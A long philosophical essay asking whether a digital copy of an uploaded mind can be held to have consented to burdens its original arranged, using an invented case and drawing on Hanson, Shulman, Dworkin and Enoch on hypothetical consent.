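# Hypothetical Consent and the Hardships of Digital Copies

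## Digital copies and the kinds of consent

A digital copy is a mind running as software that starts with the memories, character and values of another mind, which continues to exist. The standard example is an uploaded human, a computer model of a person's brain detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Such a model is called an emulation, upload or "em". Anyone who has the model as a file could run it twice, creating two minds with the same past. The newer one might be given hard, dull or short-lived work for the older one's benefit. One defence of this practice is that the original chose the arrangement and the copy shares the original's values, so the copy would consent to it too. The strength of this defence depends on what a copy is and which kind of consent the defence relies on.

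### What counts as a copy

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This distinction matters for the argument about consent because there is little reason to think that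 a program has someone's values if it has only picked up her turns of phrase.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes three kinds of uploading by what happens to the brain. Destructive uploading slices and scans the brain, which does not survive. Gradual uploading replaces it neuron by neuron. Nondestructive uploading leaves the brain intact, so it results in two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. He finds it natural to say that only BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, though DigiDave "presumably has some rights".

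Philosophers disagree about whether DigiDave would be conscious. Biological theorists hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, while functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because of a thought experiment in which working electronic parts replace a person's neurons one at a time. The person's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to believe either that experience vanishes at a single swap or that it fades without the person noticing. The question about consent depends on something like his conclusion, because if a copy has no experiences, nobody would suffer the tedium or need to give permission.

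### How far off this is

As of November 2026 no one has emulated a human mind, and no one is close. The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues places work on the human brain at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece anyone had mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. Supercomputers have run models of roughly human size, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons, and they don't model any particular person because there was no human wiring diagram to work from. No one has recorded the activity of a whole brain at single-cell resolution in any animal, according to the survey's short companion, State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025).

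The survey is a year old. The biggest claim since then came in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body, hopes to upload a mouse within two years and treats the human brain as a long-term goal. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, examines the underlying brain model, which another group published in 2024. The model takes only two things from the fly's wiring map: which neurons connect and by how many contacts. Another program predicted the chemical type of each synapse, and every neuron has the same firing threshold because nobody can measure thresholds cell by cell. When current is fed into the model's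 sugar-sensing cells, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, which is how a real fly responds to sugar. Researchers also tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some held while others failed. It is debatable whether this counts as emulation, and the fly map has only 139,255 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

Human brain emulation still appears to be far off. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, describes it as "likely a few decades away". This estimate is not independent of the survey, because Anton Arkhipov, the scientist the institute features, co-wrote the survey. According to University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, a press release on a 2026 review article, a synapse-level map of a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic reach. The Transmitter's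 *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that Stanford was only starting on 2 November 2026. The project is to train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people, which will take five years to collect. Zanichelli and colleagues consider functional MRI, one of the project's methods, too coarse for emulation. A model trained on a hundred people is also not obviously a copy of any of them.

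### Ada and her copy

In this invented case, Ada is an uploaded analyst who lives on a server, pays for her running time, and has friends and savings. A client offers her a fee for thirty days of audit work, matching ledger entries to invoices in a sealed virtual office. The records are confidential, so no messages can go in or out. The work would not injure her, but she would find it lonely and extremely boring. She signs the contract, makes a copy of herself on Sunday night and takes the month off. The copy does the audit, and Ada keeps the whole fee.

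The copy wakes with all of Ada's memories up to Sunday night, including those of deciding on this plan and looking forward to the rest. Nobody has deceived Ada or altered the copy to make it enjoy auditing. Both minds run at the same speed. Holden Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* that software minds can run at different speeds, but a faster copy would still live through thirty days of ledgers, and the client would only get an earlier answer. When the audit is over, the office opens and the copy goes on living as a separate person, without the money. In a harsher variant, Ada deletes the copy on the last day, so the audit is the only life it has had apart from hers.

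Ada is both the original and the copier, meaning the one who decides that there will be a copy. A company or a developer could also be the copier. It is a little harder to say what makes Ada the original than it was with Dave, because BioDave has the old body, while Ada and her copy are the same kind of software. "Original" here means the mind that goes on with Ada's life, with her savings, her friends and her month off. Being the original does not settle who should have the fee, because Chalmers's thought about possessions covers what Ada owned on Sunday, and the copy earns the fee afterwards.

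Karnofsky describes a well-regulated society of digital people that would forbid much of this. Anyone who makes a copy must guarantee it a reasonably long life, and copies have rights and owe their creators nothing. Under those rules Ada could not delete her copy, and presumably the copy could leave the sealed office on the first morning. He also describes the opposite, where whoever owns a server may run anything on it and people make copies of themselves for forced labour.

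### Consent to being copied

Ada agreed to all of this, and recent writing about consent and "digital duplicates" is mostly concerned with agreement of her kind. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm define duplicates as partial, at least semi-autonomous recreations of real people in digital form. A chatbot tuned on somebody's letters would be one. Their "minimally viable permissibility principle", which Danaher quotes in full in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), permits a duplicate where five conditions hold:

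- there is informed consent to its creation and ongoing use;
- it realises at least some minimal positive value;
- its dealings with third parties are transparent;
- there is appropriate mitigation of harms and risks;
- nothing about the context requires the real person's presence.

The wording does not specify whose consent is needed. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract*, a commentary that builds on the principle, takes the condition to mean that nobody may make a duplicate without authorisation. Others in the field also have in mind the consent of the person being copied. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), which aims at an international consensus, treats duplicates as tools for particular contexts and lists "information permission" among the values that should govern them, along with transparency,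 authenticity and appropriate access. One of its co-authors, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, says in sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* that consent should always be obtained before a personalised language model is made, and that no law currently stops people from skipping this step.

Ada meets Danaher and Nyholm's conditions, except possibly the one on harm. She knew what she was agreeing to, the audit has some value, the client can be told who is doing it, and auditing ledgers does not require anyone's authentic presence. She might fail the condition on harm, but only if the copy counts among those who can be harmed. This is no criticism of the principle, which Danaher and Nyholm wrote for partial recreations, not whole minds. But Ada can give all the consent this literature requires without anyone asking the copy, who does the work, for its consent.

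### Five things people call consent

Having the copy's consent could mean several things, a couple of which are not strictly consent.

**Actual consent** is permission that the affected person gives, by word or deed. For example, a patient hears what a knee operation involves, asks about the risks and signs the form. The consent counts only if the patient understands roughly what will happen and is free to refuse.

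**Tacit consent** is actual consent that a person gives without saying so. Suppose the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone minds running until six, and nobody answers. Their silence is consent because everyone heard the question, knew how the chair would take silence, and could easily have objected. If the chair had emailed the question to people on holiday, their silence would not be consent.

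**Hypothetical consent** is permission that a person has not given but would give if asked under stated conditions. Suppose water is pouring through a man's ceiling and he can't reach the family upstairs, so he gets a locksmith to force their door. The family would have agreed if he had asked. The stated conditions matter because the family might say yes if told about the leak but no if also told the price of the door.

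**Substituted judgment** means deciding for someone who cannot decide, by asking what that person would choose given their own values. Suppose a daughter has to pick a care home for her father, who has advanced dementia. She would want the one near the theatre, but he has avoided crowds all his life, so she picks the one by the fields. He has not agreed to this, but somebody has to choose, and she has the standing to do it. Jecker, Nie and Ho (2026), in *What might Confucius say?*, consider digital doppelgängers as an aid to such decisions for patients who are dying or comatose. Ada's case reverses the roles, because the person would be speaking for the software.

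**Retrospective endorsement** is the affected person's approval after the act. A boy whose parents make him take swimming lessons may be glad of it at thirty. His gladness is some evidence that his parents judged well, but people can also come to approve of what happened to them because they have adjusted their wants to the options they had. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences.

### What consent does, and why the copy cannot give it in time

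Consent changes what one person owes another. Suppose Tom has a claim against his friend that she not ride off on his bicycle. She then has a duty to Tom not to take it, and she wrongs him if she does. If Tom says "go ahead," he waives the claim and releases her from the duty. She is then borrowing the bicycle rather than stealing it, and although the ride may still be foolish, it does not wrong Tom.

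Only the holder of a claim can waive it. Tom cannot give his friend permission to take his sister's bicycle, however alike he and his sister are and however sure he is that she wouldn't mind. She can authorise him to lend it, and law and custom give parents and guardians some power to decide for others, but something has to confer that power, and resemblance usually doesn't. Many philosophers also think that nobody can waive certain claims, and their usual example is the claim against enslavement. This might bear on the variant in which Ada deletes the copy.

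If the copy is a person, it presumably has its own claims against a month of confinement and unpaid work, and in the harsher variant against being killed. From here on, "burdens" means hardships that a copy bears because of the terms on which someone created it. When Ada decides on Sunday night, the copy does not yet exist, so it cannot waive its claims. A comatose patient cannot answer either, but could have left instructions before the coma. The copy's only past is the one it shares with Ada. Someone who thinks that the Ada of Sunday afternoon is equally the past of both minds may say that she could speak for both, while someone who thinks that a new person began on Sunday night will say that she spoke only for herself.

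The copy has no claims to waive on Sunday, because it does not yet exist, but it does exist from Monday, when it has to do the work. An electrician who botches the wiring in a nursery wrongs the child who gets the shock, even if the child was born years after the job. The comparison is imperfect, because Ada created the copy and the electrician did not create the child. If the copy's alternative was never to exist, it is harder to say that the terms left it worse off (the non-identity problem). That problem seems less serious here than in most cases, since Ada could apparently have made the same copy and offered it half the fee.

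Ada therefore cannot get actual or tacit consent when she decides. She can ask the copy on Monday and stop if it refuses, but by then she has already made it and signed the contract. The copy can give its endorsement at the end of the month at the earliest, and in the harsher variant there is hardly anyone left to give it. On Sunday she has only hypothetical consent and substituted judgment, and the evidence for both is Ada herself. She knows the copy's values as well as anybody could, but one of them is her wish for a month's rest. That wish is self-regarding, meaning that it refers to whoever holds it, unlike an impartial wish that the accounts be correct. The copy will therefore wake up wanting a month's rest for itself.

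## The argument that a copy would agree because its original did

On Sunday night nobody can ask the copy anything, but Ada can ask herself, and for an instant her mind and the copy's will be exactly alike. The defence of her plan rests on this. In full it goes:

1. At the moment of copying, Ada and her copy have the same values.
2. Ada knows the terms, and she approves of the copy's creation and of its burdens.
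3. A mind with Ada's values would therefore approve of them as the copy.
4. If the copy would approve of something, others may treat it as having consented.
5. So the burdens do not wrong the copy.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction, because the writers who come closest to making it were mostly forecasting or arguing about something else. Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, premise 3 is a prediction about a mind in a new position, and premise 4 is a moral principle. Someone could therefore accept all the argument's assumptions about Ada's psychology and still reject its conclusion.

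### What each objection denies

Premise 1, that the two start with the same values, is close to true by definition, since a copy that woke up with different values would not be a faithful emulation. Its weakness is that it applies only "at the moment of copying". The audit lasts thirty days, and by the tenth the copy may see things differently. Someone who raises the objection from divergence can accept the premise and still argue that it covers too little time.

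Premise 2 depends on Ada's approval being informed and sincere. She gets a fee and a month off, so she may be approving of those without thinking hard about the rest of the arrangement. She has done dull work before, but presumably never while remembering that she had expected to be on holiday, as the copy would. If a company makes the copy, the premise may be false, because the company may never have asked the original.

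The "therefore" in premise 3 is unjustified. Ada approves of a plan in which somebody else does the audit, and it doesn't follow that anyone with her values would approve of doing it. Similarly, two passengers who each want the last seat on a train have the same wish, in a sense, but their wishes conflict.

Premise 4 treats a prediction that someone would consent as if it were their permission. Tom may be certain that his sister would lend him her bicycle, but she still hasn't lent it. Somebody may also have produced the approval, by designing a mind to agree or by copying only people who agree to anything. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of very tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it is able to give it. But they don't think informed consent reliably protects even minds as capable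 as a human adult. They also advise against making a mind that will probably be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist. Anyone who agrees with them can accept the first four premises and still deny the conclusion, because an act may be wrong even if the copy consents to it.

### Evidence, authority or identity

The argument also changes a good deal with what one takes Ada's choice to be.

On the most modest reading, Ada's choice is evidence of what the copy wants. This reading requires no theory of personal identity, because the choice of a stranger with Ada's values would be equally good evidence. It also allows better evidence, such as an objection from the copy on Monday morning, to overturn the conclusion.

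On a more ambitious reading, Ada has the authority to accept the burdens on her copy's behalf, whether or not the copy would have agreed. It is hard to say where that authority comes from. People do bind their later selves, as when someone takes out a mortgage at thirty that she will still be paying at fifty. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances might share rights and responsibilities in a similar way, for instance over intellectual property or a reputation. But the woman with the mortgage also has the house at fifty, while Ada's copy gets only the burdens.

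Consent might also come from a guardian. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that a guardian or an ethics committee can consent on behalf of a "mindclone", a software mind built from a person's stored records, before it exists, much as parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. The essay requires that whoever consents has the patient's best interests in mind and is not mainly concerned with the experiment's success. Ada would make a poor guardian because she is mainly concerned with getting the audit done and having a rest.

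Authority also raises the question of who can withdraw the permission. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), a paper on AI imitations of real people in Holocaust testimony, asks whether consent to being duplicated can be revoked, and whether anyone can truly give it, since nobody can truly consent to slavery. Revocation is a harder question when the duplicate is a whole mind. The copy can revoke the permission on Monday if it inherits Ada's authority along with everything else, but if only Ada can revoke it, the copy is under another person's control for a month.

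On the boldest reading, Ada's choice is the copy's own consent, because the two are the same person. IEET argues that a mindclone and its original are one person, so the original's request satisfies the requirement of consent, just as a person may authorise twenty-two plastic surgeries on her own face. On this view, any pain or fear the mindclone feels belongs to somebody who already existed and now runs on both a brain and a computer. If this is right, premises 3 and 4 are unnecessary, because the copy consented when Ada did on Sunday. Nobody has to predict what the copy would say or treat a prediction as permission.

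The surgery patient, however, has the sore face herself, whereas Ada won't feel the tedium and the copy won't get the rest. Calling them one person doesn't reduce the tedium either: according to Bostrom and Shulman, two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If the copy refuses, the identity reading also implies that one person is consenting and refusing at the same time, and it gives no reason to prefer Ada's answer to the copy's. Ordinarily, someone who agrees to a job on Sunday can still quit on Monday, even if she owes the client something for quitting.

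### Hanson's contract lawyer

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) makes an argument much like the first three premises in *If Uploads Come First*. He writes that copying an upload produces two identical minds, which then diverge as their experiences differ. His main example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether the world contains more minds like hers. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy will start without them.

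Hanson thinks the original might agree to be copied if she decided that the copy would find its life worth living. She can judge this by her own standards. The copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, have to cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are far enough above that minimum, she might even agree to a copy that begins life in debt for its brain and body.

This is quite a good way to predict what a copy will think. But the lawyer is predicting how her copy will judge its life as a whole, compared with no life at all. Ada's copy could easily pass this test. It spends a month on ledgers and then has perhaps many decades of freedom, so it may be very glad to exist and still think it should have had the fee. Premise 2 requires the copy to approve of every term as well as of being created. The lawyer also has little to gain from her copy, which will compete with her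 for work, whereas Ada makes hers in order to gain from it.

Later in the article, Hanson writes that uploads who copy themselves many times may become poorer on average but wouldn't think this bad. He argues that their choice to copy shows they would rather be many and poor than one and rich. This argument moves quickly from the people who chose to copy to the people who live on the low wages. Hanson could reply that these are often the same people, because in his scenario the copies drive down their original's wages too. That seems fair in the lawyer's case, but it doesn't apply to Ada, who won't do any auditing.

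Hanson allows that some uploads, "perhaps even most", would not accept the lawyer's reasoning. His forecast requires only a few who do, because they would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest wage they were willing to take.

### Ten thousand copies who don't complain

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the article in a 2004 book as a "dismal, elitist utopia". He and Hanson argued about it by email in 2006, and a journal published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Most of it concerns wages and redistribution, and Hanson insists that his article was mainly a forecast rather than a recommendation.

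The passage closest to the consent argument is about law enforcement. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an upload and the law sets the wage at $100. John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Obeying the law would cost him $1,000,000 a year, while secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus whatever he spends on hiding the computers. "Presumably John's copies of himself are not going to complain about the arrangement", Hanson writes, so regulators might have to inspect every computer capable of running an upload efficiently.

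The prediction is plausible, but the copies might keep quiet for several reasons. They may think the business worthwhile or expect a share of it. They may also have no way to reach anybody from a hidden machine, and John has spent money to make sure nobody finds them. If they cannot reach anybody, their silence is not even tacit consent.

Hanson doesn't treat John and his copies as a single person either. When the debate turns to counting the poor in a world full of copies, he leans towards treating copies mostly as separate, because they diverge so quickly. Hughes agrees, except where copies are so tightly networked that separate identities never form. Ada's copy clearly falls outside that exception, because it spends a month alone in a sealed office.

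Hughes would like to do what Ada does. He imagines sending a copy of himself to work while he stays home to read and cook, as people do in David Brin's novel *Kiln People*. But Brin's copies live only 48 hours, and they have existential crises over whether they are the same as the original or separate people with a right to life. The novel isn't evidence about emulations, but it illustrates a possibility that premise 3 doesn't account for, that a copy might remember the plan perfectly well and be unsure whether the plan was ever its own. Hughes sees this as a reason to introduce copying cautiously. He also suggests a law requiring every upload to spend at least 30% of its processing on its own unpaid interests, which would protect a copy no matter what its original had agreed to.

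### Copies willing to sacrifice themselves

Ada's copy gets nothing from its month of work except the knowledge that Ada is enjoying her month. Some copies might be content with that. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He expects competition to favour such groups. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy on a task of less than an hour, delete the copy and start another from the same saved state. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. Members of a superorganism would go along with it, but "self-concerned individuals would prefer to escape".

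Some might consent because of their beliefs about personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, and someone who agrees with him may not much mind being deleted if a very similar mind carries on. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. But Shulman points out that the question concerned only a person's future self. It didn't cover two copies living side by side, which is Ada's situation.

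Others might care about something beyond themselves. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Premise 3 looks much more plausible in this case because every copy has the same country, so the copies will probably approve of what the original approves of. It looks less plausible for an audit that lets Ada rest, unless the copy cares about Ada's rest as much as Ada does.

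Shulman doesn't assume that copies will care about one another. If A creates two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, B may still care only about B's own future. Shulman observes that A would then want to change B and C so that they cared equally about each other, because that would best satisfy A's preferences. A wouldn't need to change them if identical starting values were enough to make copies look after one another.

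### Terms agreed before creation

Hanson doubts that so much loyalty is necessary. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to the paper, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. He thinks emulations even have an advantage, because copies can agree to the terms of their lives "before they are created". An emulation would agree to start with certain resources and to stop living when it could no longer pay for its upkeep. This would select somewhat for emulations that accept such deals peacefully, but probably much less than a superorganism would require.

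A copy can't literally agree to the terms before it is made, because only the original is there to agree. The original's agreement could count as the copy's if they were the same person, or if the original had authority over the copy. Otherwise Hanson can only mean that the copy *would* agree, and contracts normally need more than that. A landlord can't hold a man to a lease by proving that he would have signed it. So the claim needs one of those two conditions before anybody can enforce the terms. It sounds most natural when the em who signs expects to live under the terms herself, whereas Ada was looking forward to a month off.

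In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, or "ems", Hanson (2016) describes workers very like Ada's copy. He calls them "spurs". A spur begins at the start of the working day and retires or ends by its close, often after a task that feels like an hour. Spurs do most of the work in this economy, and Hanson lists auditing among their jobs because they can help keep records private. He expects ems to think of a spur's end as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as death.

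That may accurately predict what the surviving ems would think. But the surviving em never had the experience, and the spur that did may not live long enough to forget it. Hanson also expects ems who can veto copies to feel more ownership of their existence. However, the original holds that veto, and the copy doesn't exist until after the decision to make it.

### Two readers argue about it

Two readers set out both sides unusually clearly in the comments under *On Disowning Descendants*, a post in which Hanson asks people to study a strange future from its residents' point of view before they reject it. The readers get to the disagreement faster than most of the published work does, although blog comments are not scholarship and a fair amount of the exchange is about the Soviet Union.

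The critic holds that an em is a separate entity and that nobody has the right to decide for it, just as nobody has the right to sell a child. The defender's answer, the argument from evidence, is that we know pretty well what the em would want because it is a copy of somebody who consented moments earlier. The critic replies that the original consented to being copied, not to being the copy, who has to start life again with nothing. An original could relax on a luxurious island while his copy did work the original would never accept for himself.

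The defender then claims that the original consented to both. He says that denying this would be like saying that someone should be painlessly killed tonight because tomorrow's self has not consented to waking up. He had been using the original's choice only as a clue to what the copy wants, but now he is using it as consent that covers the copy. The comparison has some force, because nobody asks tomorrow's self for permission before accepting a dull job. But a sleeper has only one successor, who gets the wages along with the work, while Ada has two, one of whom gets only the work.

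Later the defender adds that personal identity is not all or nothing, and that anyone who thinks of tomorrow's self as himself may think of a copy in the same way. The critic says that this would not comfort a copy whose original mistreated it, since the copy would have no memory of the island. The defender answers that people may also ruin their health and leave their future selves to suffer. That reply works against someone who thinks people may treat their future selves however they like, but others might conclude that Ada's plan would be questionable even if she were going to do the unpaid audit herself.

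The defender and the critic disagree partly about what a copy's life would be like. The defender imagines copies who own themselves and can shut down painlessly whenever they want. The critic imagines copies who must work or die, and sees little practical difference between that and slavery, though he would accept copying if creators had to help their copies get established. A copy that stays when it could leave and find other work gives something like actual consent, but staying is much weaker evidence of agreement if the only way to leave is to die.

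### How well Ada knows her copy

The defender argues more convincingly that a copier's consent is stronger than a parent's. People deciding to have a child know almost nothing about its temperament, whereas Ada knows her copy's in detail, including how long it can look at a column of figures before losing focus. She remembers every tedious month and what she thought of it afterwards, and things she has never told anyone. The copy is also an adult from the start, so if she has misjudged it, it can tell her within minutes, provided she gives it the chance.

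The argument is most convincing if Ada's case is changed a little. Suppose she did last year's audit herself, in the same sealed office, and thought the fee was a fair price for the month. This year the copy will do the audit and keep the fee. It will remember last year's audit and judge it by her standards, so she can predict that it would accept about as reliably as anyone can predict another mind's choice. The first three premises then hold, at least for Monday morning. A critic would have to attack premise 4 and explain why it is not enough that the copy would almost certainly agree, or argue that thirty days alone would wrong even somebody who agreed to them. Ada has no such record for the terms she actually offers, because she has never done thirty days of ledgers without pay.

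## What hypothetical consent can and cannot justify

Suppose the prediction is right, as it probably is if Ada did last year's audit herself and the copy keeps this year's fee. Nobody has asked the copy, but according to premise 4, others may treat its likely approval as consent. Philosophers have debated that principle for decades, mostly as it applies to governments and hospital patients.

### Dworkin's painting

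The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. *The Original Position* (1973) criticizes John Rawls's argument that rational people would agree to two principles of justice if they had to choose without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin grants for the sake of argument that people would have agreed, but asks why an agreement nobody made should matter to anyone now. He writes that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weak sort of contract.

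If a man signs a bad deal because he has miscalculated his interests, his signature is still in itself a strong reason for holding him to it. A prediction that he would have signed gives no such reason. Dworkin imagines two poker players who find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, and the other, who is about to win, refuses. The first player may say that the second would have agreed to this rule before the game. That may well be true, but it only draws attention to how fair the rule is. If the second player can show that the rule is unfair, his hypothetical agreement gives him no further reason to accept it.

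Dworkin adds that the player might have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted a game. In that case he can admit that he would have agreed, and say he was lucky that nobody brought it up. The same might be true of a copy. Perhaps Ada's copy would accept thirty days of unpaid work if the alternative were never to exist. But nobody made it that offer, and the fact that it would have given in is a poor reason to hold it to those terms once it is running. (Whether existing makes up for the burdens is a separate question, about how to compare a life with no life at all.)

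Dworkin's clearest example is about a painting. On Monday its owner doesn't know what it is worth and would sell it for $100 if anyone offered. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

The size of this problem for Ada depends on what the copy has left to discover. If Ada did the audit last year, the copy knows on Monday what the month will be like, so it may have nothing unpleasant left to discover. In the original version, the copy has no such memory and may find after a few days that the work is much worse than Ada supposed. It is then in the same position as the owner on Wednesday, and telling it what it would have said before it knew doesn't help.

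If the owner had actually sold the painting on Monday, he would have had to hand it over. Anyone who thinks that Ada and her copy are one person can therefore reply to Dworkin that this contract isn't hypothetical, because Ada signed it. Everyone else needs a reason to think that a predicted agreement can have any moral force.

### The unconscious patient

In one of Dworkin's examples, a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would agree to a transfusion, Dworkin says, this helps to justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. The prediction is about what the man wanted at the time and in the circumstances of the doctor's decision, so he loses nothing by not being consulted, whereas the owner in Dworkin's painting example would lose a valuable work.

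Ada's copy falls somewhere between the two. On Sunday night nobody can consult it, just as nobody can consult the patient. But the doctor has to act before the man wakes up, or he may never wake, whereas Ada can start the copy and talk to it before it opens a ledger. The comparison with the patient therefore applies, at most, to making the copy. Even if the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that doesn't mean the hospital may put him through a month of physiotherapy after he wakes without asking him.

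The comparison fits other decisions about copies much better. Suppose the copy's software crashes on the twelfth day, and a technician can save it only by restoring the previous evening's backup, which would erase a day's memories. The copy can't answer and delay will make the damage worse, but Ada can predict quite reliably what it would want. Here it seems reasonable to act on her prediction.

### Whether the prediction does any work

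Someone might suspect that even in the hospital the prediction is idle, and that what justifies the transfusion is simply that it will save the man's life. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out this suspicion as an argument, roughly as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
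3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

David Enoch, a philosopher of law and ethics, accepts the argument through step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. He compares it with an argument about the sciences. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, and several different structures might make it soluble. A biologist may need to know only that it dissolves, and an explanation based on one particular structure would be too narrow. So solubility explains something even though physics explains solubility.

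Consent might work the same way. The patient might agree out of fear of death, obedience to doctors, love of life or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead whatever her reason, then what matters is that the patient would agree. Ada's copy might likewise accept the audit for the money or out of professional pride, and perhaps nobody needs to know which.

Enoch recognises that this reply has limits. It shows only that the argument against hypothetical consent is inconclusive. Sometimes we would also want to know why someone would agree, as with Dworkin's player, who badly wanted a game. A copy that would agree only because it saw no way out of the office is in a worse position than one that would agree because it wanted the fee.

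Anyone who relies on hypothetical consent must also show that a prediction can do what actual consent does. Enoch points out that a thirsty person gets no relief from learning that there would have been water under other conditions. The value of a hypothetical substitute depends on what the real thing was for, so he proposes asking why actual consent matters in each kind of case, and then whether a prediction could serve the same purpose.

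### Having the say, and living by one's commitments

Enoch thinks that consent protects two things, both of which people call autonomy.

Enoch illustrates one of them with two unconscious patients who need blood transfusions. If they were awake, one would refuse because she is a Christian Scientist, and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks that the doctor may treat the frightened patient, and that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. Since both would refuse, their predicted answers can't explain the difference. Enoch suggests that it depends on how closely each refusal is tied to the patient's deep commitments. She identifies with her faith and wants it to guide what she does, whereas the frightened patient may see his fear as an affliction and would gladly lose it. Going against her faith is an assault on who she is. Enoch calls the value at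 stake **nonalienation**, which means roughly that a person can live by her own deep commitments.

The other value is **sovereignty**, or having the final say over what is one's own to decide. Enoch's daughter worries about his health and sometimes won't pass him the salt. Unsalted food doesn't threaten his deep commitments, but it is his dinner, and if he insists, he should get the salt. It doesn't matter that he would have decided otherwise under other conditions, because he has actually decided. Enoch thinks sovereignty is also what matters most in consent to sex, and that it is central to politics, since a dictator who governed in line with everybody's deep commitments would still be a dictator.

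In his view, hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but never sovereignty. On this account, premise 4 is at best half right, and even that half needs some rewording. The relevant consent depends on what the copy's deep commitments would lead it to accept, which may differ from what it would say if asked.

Ada is very well placed to judge this about her copy, because she knows which of her own reluctances she stands by. Suppose she finds ledgers dull and is a little ashamed of how quickly her attention wanders, but cares a great deal about honest accounts. The copy's groan on Monday morning is then something like the fear of needles, and the work suits a commitment it really has. But suppose instead that Ada once had an employer who lived off other people's unpaid work, and she has arranged her life to avoid being in that position again. A copy that works unpaid so that Ada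 can take a holiday is then much closer to the Christian Scientist.

The copy might still say yes. Enoch considers a Christian Scientist who is as committed as anyone but would give in and ask for a blood transfusion if he faced death. If this man is unconscious, the doctor can predict that he would ask for the transfusion, even though it violates his deep commitments. Enoch admits that he isn't sure what the doctor should do. A copy that would agree to Ada's terms against its own principles raises the same difficulty, which premise 4 does not address.

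Sovereignty is the more serious problem for Ada. Enoch thinks it is mostly irrelevant when a patient is unconscious, and the same could be said of the copy on Sunday, when there is nobody whose decision Ada could override. But by Monday the copy can make its own decisions. The month is part of its life, and because the contract allows no messages in or out, it has no say in how it spends that time. On Enoch's account, the sealed office is therefore harder to defend than the tedium. The client's need for confidentiality doesn't obviously require sealing the office, since Ada could have installed a button that stops the work without sending out any records.

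Enoch also mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. If Ada is like this, her copy is too, and the more faithfully it has inherited her values, the more it will mind that nobody asked. Enoch suggests that in such cases we might ask what an ideal adviser would want others to do to the person as she actually is. For a copy like this, the adviser would presumably say that Ada should ask first.

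Enoch doesn't settle whether sovereignty or nonalienation is more basic, but there is some evidence about which one ordinary people look for in consent. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, the abstract of a talk, describes studies in which people counted consent as valid so long as the person was capable of deciding autonomously, even if the decision was neither rational nor authentic. That sounds closer to sovereignty than to nonalienation. If so, most people require something other than the nonalienation that hypothetical consent can supply. But the studies concerned decisions that somebody had actually made, and they don't show what participants would say about a patient, or a copy, who hadn't decided anything.

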